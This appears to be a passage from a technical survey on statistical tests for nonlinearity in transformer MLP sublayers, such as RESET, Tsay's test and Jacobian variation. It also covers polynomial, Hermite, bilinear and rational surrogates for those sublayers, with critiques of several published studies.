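Keenan (1985) derived a similar test from the Volterra series, which expands a system's output into terms of rising degree in its inputs. In a linear system, every term above the first degree is zero. The second-degree part of any system with d inputs has the form xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries. Keenan's test estimates only the coefficient of ŷ², which amounts to assuming that A is a multiple of ββᵀ. Castle and Hendry (2007), in *A Low-Dimension Collinearity-Robust Test for Non-linearity*, call Keenan's test a special case of RESET. The test works best when the curvature lies along the linear fit. Chan, in *Keenan.test*, the manual page for a software version, describes it as optimal against small departures in the direction of the squared linear function.

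Tsay (1986) dropped the assumption about A. His test adds all d(d + 1)/2 squares and cross-products as separate terms and applies an F test to the whole group. It can detect any quadratic departure from linearity but requires estimating many more coefficients.

White proposed a different set of terms in 1989, and *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models* (Lee, White and Granger, 1993) compared the resulting test with alternatives. The added terms are the outputs of hidden units like those in a small neural network, ψ(γᵀx), where ψ is an S-shaped curve and the weights γ are random. The analyst regresses the residuals of the linear model on x and a few principal components of these outputs, because the raw outputs are too strongly correlated to use directly. If the true function is linear, n times the R² of this regression follows a chi-squared distribution.

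Lee and colleagues ran the tests on artificial series with known equations. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 series, each with 200 observations, for which a test rejected linearity at the 5% level.

| True relationship | RESET | Tsay | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the input, plus noise | 95.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Exponential of the input, plus noise | 59.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Product of a past value and a past shock | 40.2 | 39.3 | 58.0 |
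| Sign of the previous value | 32.7 | 15.0 | 98.9 |
| Two linear rules with a threshold | 7.0 | 4.2 | 79.8 |

In the system in the last row, each value is 0.9 times the previous one if the previous one was between −1 and 1, and −0.3 times it otherwise. RESET and Tsay's test reject linearity for this system about as often as they would for a linear one. The rule treats positive and negative values symmetrically, so the errors of a linear fit are uncorrelated with squared values. A ReLU network also applies different linear maps in different regions, so the poor results on threshold systems are a reason for caution when using these tests on MLPs.

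No test did best everywhere, and the neural-network test's result depends on its randomly drawn weights. For the US Treasury bill rate, five draws gave p-values from 0.001 to 0.243. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend several draws with a correction for multiple testing.

### A nonlinearity that RESET misses

Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal inputs. The covariance of x₂ with x₂² is E[x₂³], which is zero, so the best linear approximation gives x₂ no weight:

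ŷ = x₁ + 1, with residual x₂² − 1

Every power of ŷ is a function of x₁ alone and the residual is a function of x₂ alone, so they are independent and the true coefficients of ŷ² and ŷ³ are zero. RESET therefore rejects about 5% of the time, as it would for a linear function, and more data do not raise that rate. Yet the function is far from linear. The linear fit explains only a third of the output variance, because x₁ has variance 1 and x₂² has variance 2.

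Tsay's test adds x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The last of these reproduces the residual exactly, RSS₁ falls to zero and F is infinite.

The weakness in this extreme example is general, because RESET tests for curvature along only one direction in the input space, the direction given by the linear fit. Castle and Hendry (2010), in *A Low-Dimension Portmanteau Test for Non-linearity*, simulated a quadratic function with and without linear terms. When they removed the linear terms, RESET's power dropped below that of their own test for every number of inputs they tried, because the fitted values then contained little information about the curved part.

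Tsay's test has too many terms to be a practical remedy in a transformer. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 inputs, which give 295,296 squares and cross-products. The test needs more tokens than terms, so it would need about ten to twenty times as many tokens as Whipp collected per MLP. A full test up to the third degree would add about 76 million terms.

Castle and Hendry designed their test for this kind of problem. It rotates the inputs to their principal components, rescales each to variance 1 and adds the terms z², z³ and z·exp(−|z|) for each component z. For GPT-2 small, that adds a manageable 2,304 terms. Since each principal component mixes many inputs, its square usually includes some cross-products of the original inputs. However, the quadratic version of the test has no power if the function contains only products of different principal components. Castle and Hendry, who work in economics,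 consider this case of limited practical relevance, but a gated MLP multiplies pairs of input directions by design. If two such directions are random and the 768 rescaled components are independent and Gaussian, the squares z² account for only about 0.3% of the variance of the product.

The neural-network test also weakens as the number of inputs grows, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given direction. A researcher could replace the random hidden units with the MLP's own neurons, but the MLP's output is an exact linear combination of their activations, so the researcher would learn nothing new from a test that included all of them.

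Shah and Bühlmann (2017), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, show that an F test for added terms is equivalent to predicting the linear model's residuals from those terms by least squares, and that any other prediction method can replace least squares. In their example, which has 442 diabetes patients and ten predictors, an ordinary F test on all the squares and cross-products gives a p-value of roughly 10%. The Lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, gives less than 1% on the same terms. If only a few of an MLP's 295,296 quadratic terms matter, a method like this has a better chance of finding them than Tsay's test. However, Shah and Bühlmann get their p-values by simulating independent random errors, and a sublayer's errors are not independent and random.

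### Running a test on a sublayer

A sublayer has no measurement noise, so any clear error in the linear fit proves that the sublayer is nonlinear, without a formal test. RESET can still test the narrower question of whether the nonlinear residual correlates with powers of the fitted values over the whole population of tokens. The randomness in this test comes from the choice of text.

RESET applies to a single output, and a sublayer has hundreds. The simplest solution is to test one output direction at a time, such as a coordinate of the output vector, a principal component of the outputs or a direction that matters to a later layer. Testing all 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 MLP at the 5% level would produce about 38 false rejections if none had the kind of curvature that RESET detects. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000065 here.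 Hochberg's method, which Lee and colleagues use to combine their random draws, is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the joint hypothesis if, for any j, the j-th p-value is at most 0.05/(m − j + 1). Hochberg's method requires some conditions on how the outputs depend on one another, whereas Bonferroni's is safe under any dependence.

A joint test of all outputs gives one p-value instead of a long list. It adds the same terms to the regression for every output, such as the squares of the fitted values along the ten output directions where they vary most. The test statistic, Wilks' lambda, is the determinant of the residual covariance matrix with the added terms divided by the determinant without them. A value well below 1 means that the terms improve the fit in at least one output direction, but that direction may have little effect on the rest of the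 model.

The textbook F distribution is wrong for a sublayer because it assumes that the errors have the same variance for every input, but the nonlinear residual is larger in some regions than in others. Lee and colleagues warn that uneven variance can give RESET the wrong rate of false rejections, and they suggest a covariance estimate that allows for it. *Testing linearity of spatial interaction functions à la Ramsey* (Gupta, Lee and Rossi, 2026) builds such an estimate into a RESET-style test for data linked by a network. The number of terms this test adds grows with the sample size.

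The F distribution also assumes independent observations, and tokens from the same document share a topic, a style and much of their context. PanelBox, a software package for data with repeated observations of the same units, deals with this problem by running RESET with cluster-robust standard errors. The same method works with documents as the clusters. Let z̃_t be the added terms for token t after regressing out x, let Z̃ be the matrix with these as its rows, and let e_t be the residual of the larger model. For each document g, add up the products:

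s_g = Σ_t z̃_t·e_t, over the tokens t in document g

The covariance matrix of the added coefficients γ̂ and the test statistic are then

V = (Z̃ᵀZ̃)⁻¹·(Σ_g s_g s_gᵀ)·(Z̃ᵀZ̃)⁻¹ and W = γ̂ᵀV⁻¹γ̂

With many documents, W follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom if the true coefficients on the q added terms are zero. The formula allows for uneven variance and any dependence within a document.

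Even weak dependence between tokens has a large effect. Suppose each document has 500 tokens, and the products z̃_t·e_t for any two of them have a correlation of 0.01. The variance of their sum is then about six times (1 + 499 × 0.01) what it would be if the tokens were independent. A sample of 100,000 tokens carries about as much information as 17,000 independent ones, and an ordinary F test would reject linearity far too often.

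PanelBox's documentation also warns that powers of the fitted values can correlate strongly with the original inputs, which makes the test unreliable. Subtracting the mean from ŷ before taking powers usually helps, as does adding only the square.

### Large samples reject almost everything

Let g be the share of the residual variance that the added terms remove, (RSS₀ − RSS₁)/RSS₀. When g is small and the sample is much larger than the number of coefficients, the F statistic is approximately

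F ≈ n·g/q

For a fixed g, F grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Suppose that two added terms remove 0.1% of the residual variance:

| Independent tokens | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 50 | about 10⁻²² |

Every row has the same sublayer and the same amount of nonlinearity, but a researcher with 1,000 tokens would find no evidence against linearity, while one with 100,000 would reject it overwhelmingly. (With 768 inputs, F at 1,000 tokens would be even lower, because the linear fit uses up most of the sample.) The GELU is not exactly linear on any interval, so the true gain from added terms is almost never exactly zero, and rejection is practically certain with enough text. The exceptions are functions like x₁ + x₂², where RESET misses the nonlinearity however large it is.

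The house-price example, with only 88 houses, shows the opposite problem. An F of 4.67 corresponds to a gain of about 10% of the residual variance, and an F of 2.57 to about 6%. The model in logarithms passes even though its relative gain is 60 times the one that leads to rejection at 100,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues compared RESET with human judgement. They showed 443 people sets of 20 residual plots, one from a misspecified model and 19 from simulated data with no defect, and asked them to pick out the plot that looked most different. In the nonlinear cases with evenly spread fitted values, RESET rejected the model 69% of the time and the viewers 32%. The viewers never rejected a model that RESET accepted. None of these samples had more than 300 observations, and the gap would probably be much wider with the larger samples common in work on transformers. Lowering the significance level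 to 0.001, 0.0001 and beyond still did not bring RESET's decisions into full agreement with the viewers'.

### What to report instead of a p-value

The gain g is a better summary than F because it does not grow with sample size. It is also useful to express the gain as a share of total output variance, g·(1 − R²), where R² is that of the linear fit. In GPT-2's third MLP, where Whipp's linear R² is 0.996, added terms that removed 10% of the residual variance would explain 0.04% of the output variance. In the ninth MLP, where R² is 0.22, removing the same share would explain almost 8%.

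The researcher should measure the gain on documents that neither model saw during fitting. Even useless extra terms reduce the error at least slightly on the fitting data, but they tend to increase it on new documents, so the held-out gain can be negative. Resampling whole documents gives a confidence interval that allows for the dependence between tokens.

An equivalence test suits the claim that a sublayer is *nearly* linear. The researcher chooses in advance the largest nonlinear share that would not matter, say 1% of the output variance, and accepts near-linearity only if the whole confidence interval for that share lies below it. A small sample gives a wide interval and so cannot establish near-linearity, whereas in an ordinary test it makes failing to reject linearity more likely.

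This bound should apply to 1 − R² for the linear surrogate, not to the gain from RESET's terms. For x₁ + x₂², the RESET gain is zero although two-thirds of the variance is nonlinear. Economists can't use 1 − R² this way because their data contain noise, but a sublayer has none. RESET and its relatives are therefore more useful for choosing the next surrogate than for deciding whether a sublayer is linear. A large gain from Castle and Hendry's squares is a reason to try a quadratic model.

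Even a strict bound on variance can mislead. Under a 1% bound, Whipp's bilinear term for llama-160m would have counted as negligible, although it removed over 40% of the added perplexity. If the aim is to replace the sublayer, the bound should be on the rise in perplexity.

### Tests on language-model decisions

Whipp did not run RESET or a related test on the MLPs. The nearest use of such a test is on the decisions of whole language models. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku to classify texts and list five weighted factors behind each decision. They made small random changes to the weights and asked the model for a new probability, repeating this 50 times per text. They then fitted a linear surrogate to predict the probabilities from the weights.

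These surrogates were checked with the Harvey–Collier test (1977), which fits the linear model to the first few observations, predicts the next one, adds that observation to the fit and continues to the end. The scaled prediction errors, called recursive residuals, average zero if the relationship is linear, and a t-test checks whether they do. The test did not reject linearity for 466 of the 529 surrogates (88%), or about 94% after excluding the 34 surrogates with an R² of zero.

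Chen and colleagues take this as support for a linear surrogate, but the support is weak. With 50 observations and five factors, two RESET terms would have to remove about 13% of the residual variance for an F test to reject linearity at the 5% level, so moderate curvature could easily go unnoticed. The Harvey–Collier test also works best with data sorted along an input, because curvature then makes successive predictions err in the same direction. In random order these errors largely cancel, and Chen and colleagues describe no sorting. The surrogates' average R² was also low, between 0.16 and 0.42 depending on the model and the task, partly because, as Chen and colleagues show, the probability hardly changes when the model is confident.

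### Jacobian variation

Access to the weights makes another check possible. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input at the point x. For an affine map it is the same everywhere. For an MLP it is

J(x) = W_out·diag(φ′(W_in·x + b_in))·W_in

and it changes with x because the slope φ′ of each neuron does. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, Stein's lemma makes the average Jacobian equal to the slope matrix of the best linear approximation. The spread of the Jacobians around that average then limits the size of the nonlinear residual:

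variance of the nonlinear residual ≤ ½·E‖(J(x) − E[J])·Σ^½‖²

For Gaussian inputs, the variance of the nonlinear residual is at most half the spread of the Jacobian. This is because a Hermite polynomial component of degree k contributes k times its variance to the mean squared slope, and the residual contains only components of degree two and above. The bound holds with equality for quadratic functions. For example, y = x₁ + x₂² has Jacobian (1, 2x₂), whose spread is 4, and half of that is 2, the variance of the residual that RESET misses.

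For other functions, the limit can be far too high. If y = x + 0.01·sin(100x) and x is standard normal, the slope varies between 0 and 2, but the sine term contributes only about 0.005% of the output variance. Strong Jacobian variation therefore proves that a map is nonlinear, but not that a linear surrogate would perform badly.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found a similar contrast in a simulation. They passed two hidden variables through a fixed set of 256 random cosine waves and trained a ReLU MLP to produce features from which a linear map could recover the variables. To confirm that the MLP was nonlinear, they checked that its Jacobian varied and counted its activation regions, the sets of inputs that activate the same neurons. An affine network has one region. In this MLP, 2,000 test points fell in 1,988 regions on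 average, so almost every point was in a different region. Yet an affine function of the two hidden variables explained 99.35% of the variance of the MLP's features. This figure covers the waves and the MLP together, so the MLP alone may be less linear.

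## Polynomial and Volterra surrogates for MLPs

A linear surrogate cannot capture any of an MLP's curvature, so the natural next step is to add squares and products of the inputs, then cubes and triple products, until the fit is good enough. Engineers call this sequence of models the Volterra series, after Vito Volterra, who introduced it in 1887.

Published results on how well polynomials approximate MLPs vary widely. Quadratic polynomials explain over 95% of the output variance of a small image classifier, but polynomials up to degree seven explain little of the nonlinear residual in GPT-2. The two tests used such different methods that this gap is only weak evidence that GPT-2's MLPs are harder to fit.

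### The Volterra series without memory

For a system with one input signal u and one output signal y, the discrete Volterra series is

y(t) = h₀ + Σ_i h₁(i)·u(t−i) + Σ_i Σ_j h₂(i,j)·u(t−i)·u(t−j) + …

where i and j count steps into the past. The first sum is an ordinary linear filter. The second gives a weight to every pair of past moments, the third-order term gives one to every triple, and so on.

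An MLP has no memory, so the lags disappear. Its input is a vector, though, so the indices run over the d coordinates of that vector instead of over time:

y = h₀ + Σ_i h₁(i)·x_i + Σ_{i≤j} h₂(i,j)·x_i·x_j + Σ_{i≤j≤k} h₃(i,j,k)·x_i·x_j·x_k + …

This is just a polynomial in d variables, with a separate set of coefficients for each output. (The lags come back with attention.)

Full polynomial surrogates need an impractical number of coefficients, as Tsay's test did. Each output of an MLP in GPT-2 small requires 295,296 quadratic coefficients and about 75.8 million cubic ones. A full quadratic surrogate for all 768 outputs needs about 227 million coefficients, 48 times as many parameters as the MLP has and nearly twice as many as all of GPT-2 small. The cubic terms would add about 58 billion more.

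The MLP itself is specified by far fewer numbers, because each neuron depends on the input only through one weighted sum, w·x. If a polynomial replaces the neuron's activation function, the neuron's quadratic term is a multiple of (w·x)² and its cubic term a multiple of (w·x)³. The quadratic part of a GPT-2 MLP is therefore a sum of 3,072 squares. Yun, Krim and Bao (2026), in *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks*, build trainable image-processing layers from the same compact form and point out that any quadratic or cubic polynomial equals a finite sum of such powers. Someone who uses the MLP's weights can avoid the huge coefficient counts that are a problem when fitting a polynomial from inputs and outputs alone.

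Strictly, a Volterra series is a kind of Taylor series, so it may converge only near the point of expansion. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* gives the example of a denoising function that is smooth everywhere but whose Volterra series converges only for small inputs. The ReLU has no Taylor series at zero because it has a kink there. Polynomials can still approximate any continuous function as closely as desired on a bounded region, so the polynomial is usually chosen to minimize average error over the inputs rather than to match Taylor coefficients.

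### Wiener's orthogonal version

Fitting plain powers has an awkward side effect. If z is standard normal, then z and z³ are correlated, so adding a cubic term changes the linear coefficient, and nobody can say how much of the variance is linear and how much is cubic. Norbert Wiener's version of the series, from 1958, removes the problem by swapping the powers for polynomials that are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. For a single input these are the Hermite polynomials:

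He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z, He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3, …

The average product of two different Hermite polynomials is zero, and the average square of He_k is k! (k factorial). An activation function φ then has the expansion

φ(z) = Σ_k (a_k/k!)·He_k(z), with a_k = E[φ(z)·He_k(z)]

and order k contributes exactly a_k²/k! to the output variance. Adding a higher order leaves the lower ones unchanged. The coefficient a₁ is the average slope from Stein's lemma, so cutting the series off after the first order gives the best linear approximation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) states the formula for inputs of any mean and variance and notes that cutting it off at any degree gives the best polynomial of that degree in mean squared error.

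For the ReLU, the coefficients a₁ to a₄ are 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399, and the total output variance is 0.341. The second-order share of that variance is 0.399²/2 divided by 0.341, or 23.3%. The table gives the share at each order for the ReLU and for GPT-2's GELU, both with standard normal inputs.

| Order | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 73.3% | 72.3% |
| 2 (quadratic) | 23.3% | 25.9% |
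| 3 (cubic) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| all higher orders | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

The cubic share is zero because ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is linear, and the second is symmetric around zero, so it contains only even orders. The same split works for the GELU. A researcher who tried degree three after degree two would see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that higher degrees would not help either. The cubic share vanishes only for inputs with mean zero, and the shares at every order change when the mean moves.

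For standard normal inputs, a quadratic explains 96.7% of the ReLU's variance, including 88% of what the linear fit leaves unexplained. The fitted curve, 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z², is still a poor match far from the centre. It gives 25 instead of 10 at z = 10, and 15 instead of 0 at z = −10. Standard normal inputs almost never reach these values, so the errors there add almost nothing to the average error, but they could dominate it if the inputs had heavier tails.

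### From one neuron to a whole MLP

The expansion carries over to a complete MLP if its input vector is Gaussian. The best polynomial of degree n is then the same MLP with each activation function replaced by its own Hermite series, cut off at order n. (The best linear approximation, with its straight line for every neuron, is the case n = 1.)

The variance at each order also has a formula. Let o_i be the output vector of neuron i, a_{k,i} its Hermite coefficient of order k, and ρ_ij the correlation between the pre-activations of neurons i and j. The output variance at order k is

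V_k = (1/k!)·Σ_i Σ_j (o_i·o_j)·a_{k,i}·a_{k,j}·ρ_ij^k

Because the correlation is raised to the power k, a sum of correlated neurons can be much more linear than each neuron. Suppose 3,072 ReLU neurons all write to the same output direction with equal weights, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Each pair reinforces the linear part with weight 0.1, the quadratic part with 0.01 and the fourth-order part with 0.0001. The sum is 96.8% linear and 3.2% quadratic, with almost nothing of higher order, although each neuron is only 73% linear. If the output weights have random signs instead, the pairs cancel on average and the MLP has about the same shares as a single neuron. The pair ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z| has no linear part and is 88% quadratic. The activation function alone therefore doesn't determine the order of an MLP, which has to be computed or measured for the trained weights.

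### Closed-form fits

Belrose and Rigg reach the best quadratic by a different route, which starts from ordinary least squares. They treat every product x_k·x_l as an extra input, so that a quadratic in x becomes a linear function of a longer vector. The least-squares formula then needs the covariances between these products and the MLP's output, which means averages of the form E[φ(z)·x_k·x_l] for every neuron. That looks like an integral over three variables, but it reduces to integrals over one. Since x_k and the pre-activation z are jointly Gaussian, x_k splits into a part that is linear in z and a remainder that is independent of it:

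x_k = α_k + β_k·z + ε_k

Substituting this for both inputs and multiplying out gives

E[φ(z)·x_k·x_l] = β_kβ_l·E[φ(z)z²] + (α_kβ_l + α_lβ_k)·E[φ(z)z] + (α_kα_l + Cov(ε_k, ε_l))·E[φ(z)]

The three remaining averages have exact formulas for the ReLU and the GELU, and can be computed by numerical integration for other activation functions. In the last term, Belrose and Rigg's printed version multiplies α_kα_l by the covariance, but their derivation requires adding the two. The same method covers gated units, because their second weighted sum is also jointly Gaussian with the other variables and becomes one more factor in the average.

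The final step takes the most computation, because least squares also requires solving a linear system with the covariance matrix of all the products. Belrose and Rigg tested the method on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, which give 307,720 squares and products, so the covariance matrix has 95 billion entries, too many for the memory of a single GPU. Solving the system takes time proportional to d⁶. For standard Gaussian inputs, the matrix is diagonal and the system is easy to solve. Rotating and rescaling the inputs turns any single Gaussian into a standard one, but this doesn't work for the mixture of Gaussians that Belrose and Rigg use to model the digits. They therefore computed the quadratic for standard Gaussian inputs and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture, so their best-known result is only partly closed-form.

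They also conclude that degree two is the practical limit, because the table of coefficients grows by a factor of d with every degree. This limit applies when the coefficients are written out. For Gaussian inputs, the Hermite version keeps the neurons instead and needs only one extra number per neuron for each degree.

### What the MNIST result means

The test network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. At the end of training, the quadratic explains over 95% of the variance of those outputs. A quadratic already explains 96.7% of the variance of a single ReLU neuron with centred Gaussian inputs, so the result is roughly what one would expect from the activation function alone. Belrose and Rigg measured the fit on samples from the Gaussian mixture rather than on the digits themselves.

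During training, the share of variance that the linear fit misses starts to climb steeply between about 500 and 1,000 steps and keeps climbing until around step 4,000, while the share that the quadratic fit misses stays nearly flat. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a "quadratic phase", in which the network moves from linear features to mostly quadratic ones. The unexplained variance falls for both fits in the first few hundred steps, which might suggest that the network is getting simpler, but this drop disappears when they measure the mismatch by KL divergence instead, so it may not mean much.

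They also checked whether the approximations pick out the input directions that the network relies on. They took the ten most important of the linear fit's 784 input directions and deleted them from every image, one after another. Deleting four pushed the real network's accuracy below 50%, and deleting all ten brought it close to random guessing, while a person could still read the digits. This is good evidence that the linear part of the approximation has captured something real, but it doesn't test the quadratic terms separately.

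### Eigenvectors and bilinear layers

The attraction of a quadratic for interpretability is that linear algebra can take it apart. For any chosen output direction, the quadratic part is xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Such a matrix has orthogonal eigenvectors v_i with real eigenvalues λ_i, and so

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i·(v_i·x)²

Each term is the squared projection of the input onto one eigenvector, multiplied by a weight. No term combines different eigenvectors, so a researcher can examine them one at a time. In Belrose and Rigg's classifier, the top eigenvector for the digit 3 comes to resemble a 3 during training. The resemblance is clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network starts to overfit and the image fills with artefacts. Because the projection is squared, v and −v have the same effect, so an eigenvector that looks like a 3 responds equally to a 3 and to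 its negative.

Bilinear layers need no approximation before this step. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study these gated layers without an activation function. Each hidden value is the product (w·x)(v·x), or in matrix form xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, and only the symmetric part of wvᵀ has any effect. The Volterra series of such a layer stops at order two for every input, Gaussian or not. (With bias terms it also has linear and constant parts.)

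In image classifiers built this way, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large enough to matter, and keeping only a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier had been trained to output "true" for images that resembled a secret target image or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear model on the same task, and its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed this similarity. The task suits the method unusually well because squaring the similarity gives the same result for an image and its negative. They also found structure in a language model, including a small circuit that flips the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not".

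Bilinear layers reached the same loss as the usual gated layers with equal training time, and a marginally worse loss with equal data. So a transformer can work well with MLPs of degree two. This doesn't show that a quadratic would fit the MLPs of an existing transformer, since training didn't constrain them to be quadratic. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers with an activation function, and that using bilinear layers instead means training a model from scratch.

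### Polynomials on GPT-2

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh tried to fit polynomials to the nonlinear residual of each MLP in GPT-2 small and reports that they "fail categorically". Balogh took 100,000 tokens, kept the 10% with the largest residuals, reduced their inputs to the first 50 principal components, built polynomial features of degree two to seven, and used ridge regression to predict the residual from them. Balogh fit the regression on 70% of the tokens and tested it on the other 30%.

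The best polynomial fits reached an R² of about 0.06 at layer 9 and 0.26 at layer 11, counting layers from 0. At layer 9, higher degrees made the fit worse. Balogh also tried five ways of clustering the tokens and fitted a separate polynomial to each cluster, but this didn't help, and the best single cluster reached 0.021. The one exception was paragraph breaks at layer 11, where a cubic reached 0.45. Balogh concludes that the MLP works more like a set of switches than a smooth curve, an idea that belongs with switching surrogates.

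Even if the reported numbers are right, they do not fully support the abstract's claim that R² never exceeds 0.06 for "highly nonlinear layers". By Balogh's own measure, the average size of the nonlinear residual, layer 11 is the most nonlinear layer in the model (44.1, against 28.1 for layer 9), yet polynomials did best there, explaining a quarter of the residual.

### Too many terms for the tokens

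The larger problem is the shortage of data. A tenth of 100,000 tokens is 10,000, and about 7,000 of those went into the fit. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,425 terms, more than three for every token. Ridge regression can still fit it, but the result may generalise badly even if the true function is an exact cubic. Balogh attributes the falling scores at higher degrees in layer 9 to overfitting. But the score of an overfitted polynomial is only a lower bound on what polynomials could explain. The problem is worse for the clusters, which have fewer tokens each, and several of their average scores are negative, meaning worse than a constant guess.

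Balogh's appendix might seem to answer this, since the result hardly changes with the number of principal components. These are the scores for degree three at layer 9, next to the size of a full cubic and the number of terms per token, assuming the same 7,000 training tokens:

| Components | Terms in a full cubic | Terms per token | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 285 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 1,770 | 0.25 | 0.043 |
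| 50 | 23,425 | 3.3 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 176,850 | 25 | 0.038 |

With 10 or 20 components there are enough tokens, so the low score is believable for those directions, but the neurons have weights on all 768 directions. Salfati's projection experiment also showed that selecting directions by variance is risky in GPT-2.

The score in the last column stays at 0.04 while the number of terms grows more than 600-fold, which is strange in itself. It would be much less strange if the features were only powers of single components (z₁, z₁², z₁³ and so on) without products between them, because there would then be only 30 terms in the first row and 300 in the last. Balogh doesn't state which cross-products the features included. At degree seven they can hardly have included all of them, because a full polynomial of that degree in 50 variables has 264 million terms, and storing them for 7,000 tokens would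 take about 15 terabytes.

If the test omitted products between components, it could not have detected most quadratic structure, because a neuron's squared term, (w·x)², consists mostly of those products. For 50 independent standard normal components and a randomly oriented w, the pure squares account for about 6% of the term's variance on average, so a perfectly quadratic MLP could score about 0.06 on such a test.

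### A second test, on all tokens

For each of the 36 MLPs in the survey, Whipp froze the exact linear fit and trained a small quadratic term on top of it, using every token and all 768 inputs rather than selected tokens and principal components. The median gain in R² was under 0.01, and the largest, at Pythia's third MLP, was 0.13. The gain had almost no correlation (0.004) with the size of the nonlinear residual. GPT-2's most nonlinear MLPs, where the linear fit left over 70% of the variance unexplained, gained at most 0.008.

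This is better evidence than Balogh's and supports the same conclusion, but it also has a limit. Whipp's quadratic term is a sum of 16 products of weighted sums. Each product is a difference of two squares, since pq = [(p+q)² − (p−q)²]/4, so the term can represent at most 32 squares, while the quadratic part of a GPT-2 MLP can have 3,072. If the neurons contributed about equally and independently, 16 products would recover around 1% of the quadratic part, however large that part was. Whipp says that the result covers only low-rank quadratics and that the rest could be "higher-order or distributed".

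One of Whipp's controls suggests that "distributed" is a large part of the answer. For GPT-2's eleventh MLP, the linear map scored 0.736 and the version with 16 products scored 0.746. Whipp also trained a two-layer network with GELU, the real MLP's activation function, but with 768 neurons instead of 3,072. It scored 0.768, recovering only 12% of the variance that the linear map missed. This surrogate had the right nonlinearity and still failed because it needed more neurons or more training data, so a small quadratic term's low score can't be attributed to its degree.

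The 16 products account for very little variance, but they apparently matter a great deal in the early part of these models. Replacing Pythia's second MLP raised perplexity by 63 points without the products and by 33 with them. For its third MLP, the products reduced the increase from 56 points to 27, and for llama-160m's fourth MLP, from 40 to 12. From the fifth MLP on, they made almost no difference.

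### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between 95% and 6% comes from scoring different targets. Belrose and Rigg score the whole output, including the linear part, while Balogh scores only what is left after removing it. If a linear map explained 94% of an output's variance and a quadratic explained 95%, the quadratic would explain only a sixth of the nonlinear residual. But the difference in targets can't explain the whole gap, because for a ReLU with standard normal inputs, a quadratic explains 88% of even the residual.

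The difference in data seems more important. Belrose and Rigg used the weights and could draw as many samples as they liked from their Gaussian mixture. Balogh had 7,000 tokens and didn't use the weights. Keeping only the tokens with large residuals removed 90% of Balogh's data and also changed what the score measured. A polynomial that fits well over all tokens can fit badly on the hardest tenth, or the other way round, so the two scores aren't comparable even for the same MLP.

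The inputs also differ. The MNIST inputs were drawn from a Gaussian mixture, which has thin tails, so they never reach the extreme values where a quadratic approximates a ReLU badly. A quadratic that fits well near the center is off by 15 at ten standard deviations, and a few tokens with extreme values in GPT-2's outlier features could make the average error large. It is quite possible that GPT-2's MLPs are far from quadratic on real text for this reason, and that a better test would confirm Balogh's conclusion.

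A better test, which none of the three studies ran, would regress the nonlinear residual of a GPT-2 MLP on its 768 inputs and the squares of its 3,072 pre-activations. This regression would have 3,840 terms instead of 296,064, and 100,000 tokens would be plenty to fit it. For Gaussian inputs, it can represent the best quadratic approximation exactly, and for real inputs it should come much closer to the best quadratic than 16 products can.

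### Rational functions

If heavy tails are the problem, a higher degree makes it worse, since z⁴ grows faster than z². A ratio of two polynomials can behave better. Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rationally Linearized MLPs*, approximate the activation function by

R(t) = P(t) + Σ_j [A_j + B_j·(t − p_j)] / [(t − p_j)² + q_j²]

where P is a polynomial of low degree. Each fraction is a bump or a wiggle centred on p_j with width q_j. Its denominator is never zero, so it stays finite everywhere and dies away far from its centre. The fractions can shape the bend of the activation function while P stays a straight line. With the same degree for P, adding the fractions reduces the error on standard activation functions by a factor of ten to a hundred.

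Rational functions don't completely fix the error in the tails. Far out in both directions, R(t) approaches the same polynomial P(t), whereas a ReLU is flat on one side and rises on the other. The fit therefore holds only on a bounded interval, as does Sehanobish and colleagues' error guarantee. If P is a straight line, the error outside that interval grows in proportion to t, much more slowly than t² or t⁴.

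They mainly aim to reduce the compute needed for inference, and they estimate R(w·x) with random projections that separate the input from the weights. Polynomials have another disadvantage here, because the random estimate of a power tⁿ has a variance of at least 3ⁿ − 1 times the square of tⁿ, which is 8 times for a square and 80 times for a fourth power. The variance for the fractions depends on the scale of the inputs and on the narrowest width q_j, not on the number of fractions.

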